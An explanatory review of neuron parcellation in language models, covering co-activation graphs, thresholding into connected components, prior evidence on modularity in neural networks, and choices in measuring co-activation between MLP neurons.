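# Neuron parcellation in language models: finding functional modules by thresholding a co-activation graph

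## Background: neurons, co-activation and the idea of parcellation

Neuron parcellation divides the neurons of a language model into non-overlapping groups, according to which neurons tend to be active at the same time. The name comes from neuroscience, where parcellation means dividing the brain into areas. A researcher runs the model over a large sample of text and records how strongly each neuron responds to each piece of it. She scores each pair of neurons by how much they are active together, discards the links that score below a chosen cutoff, and identifies the clusters formed by the remaining links. Each cluster is a candidate module, meaning a group of neurons that performs some function together and largely independently of the rest.

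No published study appears to have applied this exact method to the neurons of a large language model. Several use similar methods but differ in the unit they group, the score they use, or how they divide the result.

### Neurons and their activations

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, known as the residual stream. The model has a stack of layers, and each layer adds to these numbers. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP, also called the feed-forward layer) processes each token on its own. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a probability for every possible next token.

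A neuron, in this setting, is one hidden unit of an MLP. In most recent models three lists of weights define it: a gate vector g, an input vector u and an output vector w. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, set out how the three combine. Let x be the residual stream at some token, after a rescaling step. The neuron computes

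a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

and the MLP adds a × w to the residual stream. The dot product g · x is large when x points in the direction of g. The function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^−z) leaves a large positive number almost unchanged and brings a large negative one almost to zero, so the first factor acts as a gate on the second.

The number a is the neuron's activation on that token. The weights are fixed after training, so a is the only thing about the neuron that varies with the text. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), a study of interventions on model components, therefore treats every intervention on a neuron as a change to this number, which multiplies a fixed vector.

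The measurement is taken here, after the nonlinearity, rather than at the MLP's output because the nonlinearity acts on each hidden unit separately. This gives individual hidden units a special status that the output's coordinates lack. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that would account for a model's choice between singular and plural verbs. They needed about a hundred times fewer units with hidden activations than with MLP outputs.

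Many of these studies use Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, lists the 8B model as having 32 layers, a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token and 14,336 hidden units in each MLP. The model therefore has 458,752 neurons, which form about 105 billion pairs.

### From a table to a graph

Parcellation starts from a table with one row per token in the text sample and one column per neuron. For Llama-3.1-8B and a sample of a million tokens, the table has about 459 billion entries. The table below is a small example with invented numbers for eight tokens and five neurons.

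| Token | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| an | 2.4 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| owl | 0.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| ate | 0.0 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| an | 2.6 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| egg | −0.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| at | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −2.1 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −1.8 | 2.3 |

Measuring co-activation requires a definition of "active". Some older models use a simpler function, ReLU, which returns exactly zero for any negative input, so a neuron is either on or off. Gated neurons have no such cutoff. Gerstner and Schütze point out that they can also take strongly negative values, in which case the MLP subtracts the output vector instead of adding it. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, recommend keeping only the 50 or so strongest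 activations and treating the rest as off. They also count the positive and negative sides of a neuron as two separate units. In the small table, we count a neuron as active wherever its value is above 1 or below −1.

Co-activation is the tendency of two neurons to be active on the same tokens. The crudest score is the number of tokens on which both are active. Neurons 1 and 2 share two tokens (both occurrences of "an"), neurons 2 and 3 share two ("owl" and "egg"), neurons 4 and 5 share two (the numbers), and neurons 3 and 5 share one ("at"). The other pairs share none.

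These scores define a graph, which is a set of points, called nodes, joined by links, called edges. Each node is a neuron, and each edge has a weight, the co-activation score of the two neurons it joins. A connected component consists of a node and every other node that can be reached from it by following edges. At this stage the five neurons form a single component because of the weak edge between neurons 3 and 5. If the researcher removes all edges with a weight below 2, that edge disappears. The parcellation is the resulting division into two components, one containing neurons 1, 2 and 3 and the other containing neurons 4 and 5.

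Neurons 1 and 3 end up in the same group, although they are never active together, because both are linked to neuron 2.

### What a parcellation would be good for

Interpretability research tries to work out how a trained network produces its outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from across the field, divides one main approach into three steps: decompose the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions. Parcellation is a proposed method for the first step, but its value depends on whether it makes the other two easier.

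Parcellation is meant to leave fewer and larger units to describe. Researchers have already described individual neurons on a large scale. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote an explanation for every neuron of the much smaller GPT-2. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, released descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version of the model trained to follow instructions. Labour is therefore no longer the main obstacle, but several hundred thousand separate descriptions do not show which neurons work together. If the same neurons fell into a thousand modules, there would be a thousand functions to describe, each shared by about 460 neurons on average.

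The second attraction is that a researcher could remove a module, or keep it and remove everything else. *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, a 2022 blog post, gives an ambitious example of success. If a researcher found the part of a model responsible for writing code and deleted the rest, the model should continue a passage of Shakespeare with code. The post cautions that one could get a similar result without finding a module, by altering the final step that turns the residual stream into words. *Configurable Foundation Models* (2024) lists grouping neurons accurately as a goal for future research, since it could spare engineers from selecting parameters one neuron at a time.

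Removing neurons in this way is called ablation. The researcher switches off chosen neurons, usually by setting their activations to zero, and observes what changes. A neuron's activation may rarely be zero in normal operation, so zero is not always a neutral value. Arora and colleagues therefore mainly use mean ablation, which replaces each neuron's activation with its average over a dataset.

To measure how far an ablation moved a prediction, researchers commonly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the model's original probability for each possible next token and q is the probability after the ablation, then

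KL(p, q) = Σ p(v) × ln( p(v) / q(v) )

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The result is zero when the two predictions are identical and grows as they part. If the intact model was certain of the next token and the damaged model gives it a probability of one half, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the damaged model gives it one in a hundred, the divergence is about 4.6.

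In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, one in each of six layers, that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", switching off the six gave a median divergence of 4.99, whereas switching off six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. The MLPs in those six layers hold 86,016 neurons in total. When the researchers switched off all of them except the six and four others that their method rates as important on a large share of all prompts, the median divergence was only 0.053.

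The work of Shilov and colleagues is the closest to the parcellation recipe, but it differs in two ways. They link neurons that repeatedly matter to the same predictions, using an estimate of each neuron's influence (an attribution) instead of its raw activation. They also divide the graph with an algorithm that searches for densely linked groups, whereas the recipe would use connected components. Their result therefore shows that small, testable groups of neurons exist, but not that thresholding raw co-activation would have found them.

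Many related studies use units other than neurons because, as Sharkey and colleagues note, single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The most common alternative is the sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature. An SAE is a small additional network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few for any one input. Each direction is a feature. These features still need grouping. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that an SAE can have millions of features, far too many for people to interpret by hand.

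### Parcellation in brain mapping

Neuroscientists were dividing the cortex, the brain's outer layer, into areas long before anyone could record its activity in a living person. In 1909 Korbinian Brodmann published a map of areas distinguished by their cellular make-up, and neuroscientists still use his numbering. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks slow changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity, later let researchers map the brain by activity as well. In resting-state fMRI, a person lies in the scanner without a task, and researchers correlate the signal at each location with the signals at the others. They assign locations whose signals rise and fall together to the same functional network. Neuron parcellation applies this idea to language models, grouping neurons that activate together across tokens rather than across moments in time.

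Brain researchers also use thresholds. *Parallel processing chains span cytoarchitectures to organize association cortex*, an April 2026 preprint by Gordon, Rajesh and colleagues, shows maps that keep only the 5% of locations most strongly connected to a chosen starting point. The maps reveal small patches of cortex linked into chains. The patches appeared in all 27 people, each of whom was scanned repeatedly, but in most cases they disappeared when the researchers averaged the data across people before making the maps. Maps of the brain based on correlated activity can therefore differ depending on how researchers pool the recordings.

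The analogy has limits. A location on an fMRI map covers many cells, while an activation in a language model is the exact value for a single unit. A patch of cortex also has physical neighbours, whereas the neurons in an MLP have no meaningful order, so shuffling them along with their weights would not change the model's output.

Other researchers have adapted brain-imaging methods to language models in different ways. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) applies independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals into their sources, to the activity of MLP neurons. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the word "parcels", but its parcels are clusters of SAE features, grouped by both how similarly the features respond and how they are distributed over the layers.

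### Structural and functional modules

Gordon and colleagues report that brain maps based on cell structure and those based on activity match reasonably well only in primary sensory and motor cortex, and that the match is especially poor in the frontal lobes. More detailed data from individuals increased the mismatch, although neuroscientists had expected better scanners to remove it.

A similar distinction applies to artificial networks. A structural module is a set of units with dense wiring among themselves and sparse wiring to the rest. It can be found from the weights alone, without running text through the model. A functional module is a set of units that do a job together, whatever their wiring. *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models* reviews measures of both sorts and finds no agreed definition of modularity; different choices often lead to different results. It also notes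 that attention does not translate easily into a fixed graph of connections, which makes the structural approach harder to apply.

In a transformer, the two kinds of module can easily contain different neurons. Neurons in the same MLP have no direct connections to each other. A neuron in an early layer can influence one in a later layer if its output vector points in a direction the later neuron responds to, but that link may have little effect if the earlier neuron is rarely active. Conversely, two neurons with no link between them may both respond to every numeral in a text.

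The parcellation method doesn't use the weights, so it can find only functional modules, and its evidence even for these is indirect. Two neurons that are both active on numerals might contribute to the same calculation, or one might help with arithmetic while the other helps format dates. The co-activation graph would connect them in either case, and an ablation is needed to tell the cases apart.

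## Evidence that neural networks contain modules

Training optimizes a network only for accurate predictions and does not require its neurons to form groups, so whether they do is an empirical question. The first systematic studies looked for groups in the connections between neurons in image classifiers. Researchers who study language models have mostly compared which neurons matter for which tasks instead.

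### Clusters in the weights

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) turned trained networks into graphs. The simplest networks were plain MLPs, in which each layer connects directly to the next. Each neuron became a node, with edges between neurons in adjacent layers. An edge's strength was the absolute value of the weight between its two neurons. The analysis never runs the network on data, so the groups it finds are structural modules.

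To score a division of the graph into groups X₁, …, X_k, they used a measure called the normalized cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ)

Here vol(Xᵢ) is the total connection weight of each neuron, summed over the group, and W(Xᵢ) is the part of that sum from connections that leave the group. A group adds 0 to the score if none of its connections leave the group and 1 if all of them do. Filan and colleagues used twelve groups, so the score lies between 0 and 12. Assigning the neurons at random to twelve equal groups would have given a score of about 11.

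No fast method is known for finding the division with the lowest n-cut, so they approximated it with spectral clustering. Let A be the matrix of edge weights and D a diagonal matrix holding each neuron's total connection weight. The algorithm computes the first k eigenvectors of D⁻¹(D − A), which give each neuron k coordinates. Strongly connected neurons tend to have similar coordinates, and k-means clustering then sorts the neurons into k groups.

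A low score could still arise by chance, because a layer with a few large weights and many tiny ones will form some clusters wherever the large weights fall. To check for this, Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer, clustered the shuffled network, and repeated this 50 times. They called a network relatively clusterable if it scored lower than its shuffled versions.

The MLPs had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned to recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing. Before training, their n-cuts were between 10.2 and 10.4. Training lowered the score in nearly every condition, but comparisons with shuffled weights gave mixed results. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, made networks more clusterable than their shuffles. Penalties on large weights lowered the n-cut before pruning (the removal of weak connections, here up to 90% of them),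 but narrowed the gap to the shuffled networks. A larger image classifier trained on small colour photographs was usually no more clusterable than its shuffles unless training included both dropout and pruning. The six largest networks, all trained on ImageNet photos, were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffles.

Pruning might produce clusters simply by removing certain connections. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), a forerunner of the study, tested this by shuffling the surviving weights among the surviving connections. The trained networks were still more clusterable than the shuffled networks, so the strengths of the connections contributed. The shuffled networks were more clusterable than networks whose connections had also been rearranged, so the layout of the connections contributed too.

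Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things independently. To encourage this, they built a task where the input was two digits side by side and the correct answer was the last digit of their sum. A network can process the two halves separately and then combine the results. In the control task, both halves showed the same digit, and the answer was that digit. Relative to their shuffles, the networks that learned to add were more clusterable than the control networks, but their n-cuts were no lower, which is modest support for the idea.

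In these experiments, some of the networks trained with a penalty on squared weights had n-cuts close to zero because a few small groups of neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest. An n-cut that low normally indicates a near-perfect division, but the bulk of each network was no easier to divide than before. The researchers retrained those networks. This failure matters for any method that partitions a graph, and a parcellation by connected components would have counted the same small groups as modules.

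### Testing whether the clusters are specialised

Several of the same researchers then studied whether such clusters have specific functions. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) measured the clusters' importance (whether the network loses accuracy without a cluster) and coherence (whether a cluster's neurons respond to the same features of the input).

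They also built a second kind of graph, an early relative of the co-activation graph. It links two neurons by the squared rank correlation of their activations over a set of images. Rank correlation compares orderings, so it does not assume a straight-line relationship. Unlike the parcellation recipe, this method studies image classifiers, uses activations from before the nonlinearity, and squares the correlation, so two neurons with opposite behaviour count as strongly linked. It also divides the graph by spectral clustering, with the number of clusters fixed in advance at 16, or 32 for the ImageNet networks, instead of applying a threshold.

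Hod and colleagues split each cluster by layer and compared each piece with 19 random sets of neurons of the same size from the same layer. Their effect measure is 2x / (x + μ), where x is the drop in accuracy from removing the piece and μ is the average drop from removing a random set. A value of 1 means the two drops are equal, and 1.05 means the drop from removing the piece is about 10% larger.

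In VGG-16, one of the ImageNet networks, network-wide clusters from the correlation graph averaged 1.13 and those from the weights averaged 1.21. In a similar network trained on the small colour photographs, the correlation clusters averaged 0.93, so the typical cluster mattered slightly less than a random set. Still, an unusually large number of that network's clusters ranked near the top of their comparison groups, so the method found some important groups even though most were unremarkable.

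The coherence results look stronger. For each cluster, the researchers generated an image that excited its neurons as much as possible. If a single image can excite the whole cluster, its neurons probably detect related things. In the network trained on small photographs, correlation clusters scored 1.33 and 1.38 on this test, depending on whether the clustering covered the whole network or one layer at a time. But the test partly measures the same property used to form the clusters, since neurons whose activations rise and fall together should be easy to excite together. Removing neurons is a more independent test, and it gave weaker results.

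The clusters did not correspond to the classes the networks were trained to recognise. In every network from which Hod and colleagues removed neurons, removing a cluster spread the damage more evenly across the classes, on average, than removing random neurons.

### Starting from the function

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, objected to defining modules by clustering neurons on connectivity or activation statistics. They argued that such a cluster need not correspond to any function, and that a neuron may do little more than carry signals for several functions. They instead started with a function and looked for the individual weights that perform it.

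Their method freezes a trained network and learns a mask, a list of yes-or-no decisions about which weights to keep. Each weight starts with a 90% chance of being kept. Training adjusts these chances so that the masked network still performs the chosen function, while a penalty removes every weight the function doesn't need. The remaining weights are the module for that function.

Csordás and colleagues looked for two properties of a modular network, which should use different weights for different functions (specialisation) and the same weights whenever it performs the same function (reuse). They found specialisation but not reuse.

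To test for specialisation, they trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, which should encourage sharing weights. But the masks for the two operations overlapped less in the hidden layers than at the input and output, and multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

In the reuse test, a network had to compute two sums, a + b and c + d. It could have used one adding module for both. When the researchers removed every weight that the first sum needed, a simple feedforward network still got the second sum right 94% of the time, while its accuracy on the first fell to 20%. A recurrent network (LSTM), which processes its input over several steps, stayed at 100% on the second sum and fell to 2% on the first. Each network had learned addition twice, in separate places. Whether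 calculations shared weights depended more on where the numbers entered and left the network than on the operation performed.

This makes it harder to get a list of functions from a parcellation. If a language model also learns the same operation in several places, a perfect parcellation would contain several modules for that operation. Those modules might be active on different tokens, so a co-activation graph would have no links between them.

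Masks also revealed class-specific weights in networks trained to classify photographs. Csordás and colleagues trained a mask on all classes but one, and applying it sharply reduced accuracy on the omitted class while barely affecting the others. Hod and colleagues found no class-specific clusters in similar networks. The results may differ partly because Hod and colleagues grouped neurons, whereas Csordás and colleagues selected weights. The masks were also trained using class labels, which the clustering did not use.

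### The search in OPT

*Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models* looked for modules in OPT, a family of language models from Meta, using the versions with 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters. The post says weight graphs are hard to use on these models because attention recomputes how strongly one token influences another for each text, and the number of these links grows with the number of tokens. Limiting the text to a single token would fix the graph's size, but there would then be no other tokens for the model to attend to.

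The post also describes a way to find modules without a graph. If modules exchange only brief summaries, information should pass through a bottleneck somewhere in the model, with fewer independent numbers than the model has room for. The search found a clear bottleneck in the first MLP layer on short inputs, but none in the attention layer. The method cannot be applied to the model as a whole, because the residual stream carries the original input past every layer and hides any bottleneck. The method also quickly runs out of memory on longer texts.

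The post's remaining experiments compared activations from ten texts: four news articles, three machine-learning papers and three pieces of code. They took the activation vector after each layer at ten positions in each text, and measured how closely the vectors from different texts pointed in the same direction. In both models, nearly all the vectors were similar in the first layer and then became less so. Towards the last layers, vectors from texts of the same kind began to resemble each other, most visibly for the papers and the code. Those from the news articles showed little resemblance, even though the articles shared a style. The post reports no strong evidence for or against modularity.

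The design could hardly have settled the question. It used only ten texts, and papers on the same subject share vocabulary. More importantly, comparing whole lists can show that a model's internal state depends on the subject, but not that a particular group of neurons is responsible.

### Specialised neurons and experts

Studies of individual neurons made more progress. In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) examined two Google models, T5 and Switch Transformer, which are small by current standards. They tested every MLP neuron in the part of each model that reads the input (for Switch Transformer, only in certain layers) on up to 576 yes-or-no problems. Of these, 529 required telling apart two senses of a word, 39 required telling true facts from false ones, and 8 came from standard language tasks such as judging whether a review is positive.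 They took each neuron's highest activation on any word in a sentence and measured how well that number separated the two kinds of example.

In each layer, they then selected the 1% of neurons that did best on each problem. Problems of the same type shared far more of these neurons than problems of different types did. In untrained copies of the models, the shared fraction was around 0.01, as expected by chance for sets of that size. Some neurons did well on both the factual problems and the language tasks, so the separation was incomplete.

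Zhang and colleagues also needed to group the neurons, and used existing groupings. Switch Transformer is a mixture-of-experts model, so some of its layers already divide their neurons into blocks, called experts, and use only some of the experts for each token. T5 has no experts, so they used MoEfication, a procedure that sorts a trained model's neurons into experts. They used only the resulting groups and left T5's computation unchanged.

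If experts are modules, neurons that are good at the same thing should be concentrated in the same experts. For Switch Transformer, the researchers compared the real experts with random groups of the same trained neurons. On language tasks, the proportion of groups that counted as specialised was 0.219 for the real experts and 0.003 for the random groups. On factual knowledge, it was 0.260 for the real experts and 0.052 for the random groups. The figures for word senses were closer, at 0.354 and 0.226, so the division into experts accounts for less of the specialisation there.

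Disturbing the activations of 3% of the experts, chosen for their link to a function, reduced performance on that function to nearly the level of guessing. Disturbing the same number of neurons, chosen individually for how well they predicted the answers, did less damage. This is one of the better arguments for studying groups of neurons, because a list of the best individual predictors evidently leaves out other neurons that the function depends on.

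Checkpoints saved during training suggest that the grouping forms before individual neurons settle into their functions. The experts' functions had largely settled after about 15% of training, whereas those of individual neurons took until about 75%.

Mixture-of-experts models are an imperfect guide to ordinary ones, since their designers impose the division into groups. *EMO* (2026) trains for modularity directly by making all the tokens of a document draw on a shared pool of experts. These experts specialise in subject areas, whereas experts trained the usual way tend to specialise in surface patterns of tokens. A small fraction of them still works when the rest are removed. Overall performance matched that of standard mixture-of-experts models, so modularity need not reduce performance. But the extra constraint also suggests that ordinary training does not reliably produce modules of this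 kind.

### Language-selective units

Neuroscientists use brain imaging to find a person's language areas, comparing activity while the person reads sentences with activity while they read strings of made-up words. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to 18 language models. It used 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, each twelve items long, and ranked units by how much more strongly they responded to the sentences.

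They then removed the top-ranked units from ten of the models. After losing the top 1% of units, the models could no longer finish "The quick brown fox". Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced fragments of words, but it could still produce "the lazy dog" after losing a random 1%. Removing only the top 0.125% of units caused a large drop on three language benchmarks, while removing a random 0.125% had little effect.

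Similar tests for other abilities gave much less consistent results. The researchers looked for counterparts to two brain networks, one that handles demanding problems and one that handles reasoning about other people's minds. Removing the units selected for demanding problems did more harm than removing random units in only three models. For the units selected for reasoning about other people's minds, this was true in only four.

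The units in this study were dimensions of the residual stream, measured after each layer, rather than MLP neurons. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 131,072 of these units. The same dimension holds much of the same information in successive layers, so deleting it also deletes what earlier layers wrote there. The experiment shows that a small part of the model's state is essential for language, but it doesn't identify which neurons produce that part.

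Interpretation is also a problem, because a model that can only produce fragments of words would fail an arithmetic test too. To show that some units serve language in particular, researchers have to remove them and find that other abilities remain intact.

### Forty-six tasks in six models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, made that comparison on MLP neurons and at a larger scale. They tested six models from four families, with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in four domains: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning. The domains follow networks that neuroscientists have identified in the human brain, although many of the tasks have never been tried on people in a brain scanner.

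Each task consists of paired prompts that differ in one detail and therefore have different answers. After "The keys on the table", for example, the verb should be "are", and after "The key on the table" it should be "is". For every neuron, the researchers computed

attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

where the gradient measures how much the model's preference for the right answer would change if the neuron's activation changed slightly. A neuron scores highly only if it registers the difference between the prompts and also influences the answer. They added up the scores over all the pairs in a task and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

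To compare two tasks, they divided the number of neurons on both lists by the number on either list, a measure called the Jaccard index. The index averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. The difference held in all six models and all four domains. Language was the most separate domain, with an index of 9.9% between language tasks and 1.0% between language tasks and tasks in other domains.

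In a model with two million neurons, these percentages would put 2,000 neurons on each task's list. Two tasks from the same domain would share about 460 of them, two tasks from different domains about 117, and two random lists about two. Even tasks from different domains therefore share far more neurons than chance would produce. But more than three quarters of a task's most important neurons are missing from the list of a typical other task in the same domain, so a domain is not a single block of neurons that switches on for every task in it.

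The researchers then tested the neurons directly. They took the top neurons for one task and, while the model worked on a different task, gave those neurons the activations they would have had on the alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 when they did not. Interfering with language neurons lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point on tasks in other domains. The earlier study lacked this evidence of selective damage. The effect was weakest, and not statistically significant, for social reasoning, where accuracy fell by 7.9 points on tasks in the same domain and 2.0 on tasks in other domains.

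The size of these drops depends a good deal on the type of intervention. The substituted activations come from a prompt with a different answer, so they push the model towards a mistake. Han and colleagues compared methods in only one model, Qwen2.5-32B. Substituting activations lowered its accuracy on formal reasoning by 32.9 points, while setting the same neurons to their average values lowered it by 8.0 and setting them to zero by 6.2. The gap between same-domain and different-domain damage remained under all three methods, but the smaller drops from the other two suggest that the models can perform fairly well without these neurons.

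The result also depends on how many neurons are on the list. The overlap figures below are averages over the six models. The accuracy figures are for Qwen2.5-32B alone, with neurons selected on one task and tested on another.

| Neurons selected per task | Overlap, same domain | Overlap, different domains | Accuracy lost, same domain | Accuracy lost, different domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
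| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

Overlap within a domain is more than five times the overlap between domains at the strictest setting, but only 1.4 times at the loosest. Han and colleagues point out that larger lists are bound to overlap more, so list size alone explains some of this decline. The rest suggests that specialisation is concentrated in a very small fraction of neurons, while a much larger number of less important ones serve several domains.

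### Could the prompts explain the result?

Tasks in the same domain use similar words. Social tasks mention people and feelings, and physical tasks mention objects and materials. If neurons simply respond to these words, the overlaps reflect vocabulary.

Han and colleagues checked this by sorting the tasks into four clusters, first by neuron overlap and then by the similarity of their prompts. They scored how well each result matched the four domains, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Neuron overlap scored 0.78. The best measure of textual similarity, from a model trained to compare sentence meanings, scored 0.39. Being in the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after they controlled for textual similarity, although the link was weakest when they used that same sentence model.

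The researchers also ran the analysis on GPT-2, which handles the language tasks but fails nearly all the others. The analysis separated language from everything else but found little structure among the three kinds of reasoning. They take this as evidence that the structure depends on solving the tasks. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because GPT-2 mostly preferred the same answer to both prompts in a pair. Attribution relies on the difference between the two, so it may have had little to detect in GPT-2.

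A shared question format could also account for part of the overlap that Han and colleagues attribute to a shared kind of reasoning. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two worked examples followed by a question, and several of the social tasks also give two examples first. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found that format alone can change which neurons a method selects. In six mixture-of-experts models, neuron sets chosen on separate samples of multiple-choice questions overlapped by 67% on average, and sets chosen on separate samples of free-form questions by 61%. The overlap between the two formats was only 35%.

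The separation between subjects does recur in other models and with other ways of selecting neurons. In the same mixture-of-experts study, the top 1% of neurons overlapped by 51–68% between samples from one domain and by 8–13% between domains. These figures are higher than those of Han and colleagues partly because they come from samples within a single domain, whereas Han and colleagues compared different tasks. *RACE* (2026) selected the top 1% of units for mathematics, for programming and for general text. Only 8.5% of the selected MLP neurons were common to all three, compared with 26% of the units selected in attention layers. This is a reason to start looking for modules in the MLPs.

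### Groups without task labels

All this evidence from language models starts with tasks, or at least types of text, that a researcher has chosen. The researcher picks the neurons that matter most for each task and finds that the lists differ. Parcellation requires a stronger condition, which is that neurons form groups separated by gaps that an algorithm could find without knowing the tasks.

Different neurons can matter for different tasks without forming separate modules. Suppose a thousand neurons are arranged along a line. Those at one end matter only for arithmetic, those at the other end matter only for grammar, and those in between contribute to both in gradually changing proportions. The top ten neurons for arithmetic and the top ten for grammar will have no neurons in common, and ablating either set will damage one ability and spare the other. Yet there is no boundary anywhere along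 the line, and a graph that links each neuron to its neighbours will be a single connected component.

The threshold results of Han and colleagues are equally compatible with such a gradient and with sharply separated modules surrounded by a large pool of general-purpose neurons. Their clustering cannot show which is right, because they grouped the 46 tasks rather than the neurons. They also set the number of groups to four beforehand.

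Of the studies in this section, the one by Hod and colleagues comes closest to a test without labels. They grouped the neurons of image classifiers by correlated activity and found some important clusters among many ordinary ones, but none that matched the classes. For language models, the attribution-based communities of Shilov and colleagues are closer to what parcellation needs.

The lists of Han and colleagues also cover too few neurons to form a parcellation, which has to assign every neuron to a module. With 46 tasks and 0.1% of neurons for each, the lists can include at most 4.6% of a model's neurons, and they include fewer in practice because they overlap.

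## Measuring how strongly two neurons co-activate

Each link in a co-activation graph is based on a number that measures how strongly two neurons co-activate. That number depends on the text sample, the definition of an active neuron, and the formula used to compare the two neurons. Researchers have made different choices for each of these, and the choices can change which modules they find in the same model.

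### The text sample

In the eight-token example, two neurons co-activated when both were active on the same token. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used a longer window in *The Geometry of Concepts*, where they grouped SAE features from Gemma-2-2b, a small Google language model. They counted two features as co-occurring if both were active anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens, because they wanted to group features that appear in the same kind of document.

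A window of that length would work poorly for parcellation. It would link neurons 1 and 3 of the example directly, because "an" and "owl" occur in the same passage. It would also count common neurons as active in nearly every window. A neuron that fires (is active) at random on one token in a thousand fires at least once in about 23% of such windows, and one that fires on one token in five does so in practically all of them.

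Scoring co-activation one token at a time misses neurons that work together across different positions in a text. Shilov and colleagues, who record activations only at the last token of each prompt, give the example "2+5=". Some neurons may process the numbers where they appear, while others do the addition at the equals sign. Both groups would contribute to the same sum without being active on the same token.

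The communities in that study were also sensitive to the data used to build the graph. This is unsurprising, because neurons for French grammar can't co-activate in a sample with no French. Half of the main prompts came from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from web pages on mathematics. The researchers added about half a million prompts aimed at particular behaviours, such as writing code or switching between languages.

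Pooling many texts can also create correlations that exist in none of them. If two neurons are more active in computer code than in prose, their activations will correlate over a mixed sample, even if they are unrelated from token to token within each program. In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by building a separate graph for every text of 256 to 1,024 tokens. The nodes in their graphs were dimensions of the residual stream, not MLP neurons. To parcellate the whole model, a researcher would still have to combine thousands of these graphs into one.

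### Activation values or a cutoff

Pearson correlation needs no definition of "active". If aₜ and bₜ are the activations of two neurons on token t, and ā and b̄ are their averages over the sample, then

r = Σ (aₜ − ā)(bₜ − b̄) / √( Σ (aₜ − ā)² × Σ (bₜ − b̄)² )

Pearson correlation lies between −1 and 1. It depends on how strongly each neuron responds, so extreme values can distort it. Suppose two neurons produce unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 1 on 10,000 tokens, and both reach 100 on one further token. Their correlation is about 0.5, entirely because of that one token. Hod and colleagues avoided this problem in image classifiers by correlating the ranks of the activations instead of their values.

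Binarizing, which reduces each activation to "active" or "inactive", also limits the influence of extreme values, but it requires a cutoff. Zero is a natural cutoff for SAE features, since most of them are exactly zero on any given token. Li and colleagues used a cutoff of 1. Gated neurons usually have activations close to zero but not exactly zero, so any cutoff for them is partly arbitrary.

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, gave each attention head its own cutoff. Attention heads are the parts of an attention layer that each determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. A head counted as active when its attention to a single token was stronger than in its median example, so every head was active on half of the examples. The same rule would work badly for MLP neurons, because it would label many near-zero activations as active. A cutoff at each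 neuron's 99th percentile would keep only strong positive responses while still making all neurons fire equally often.

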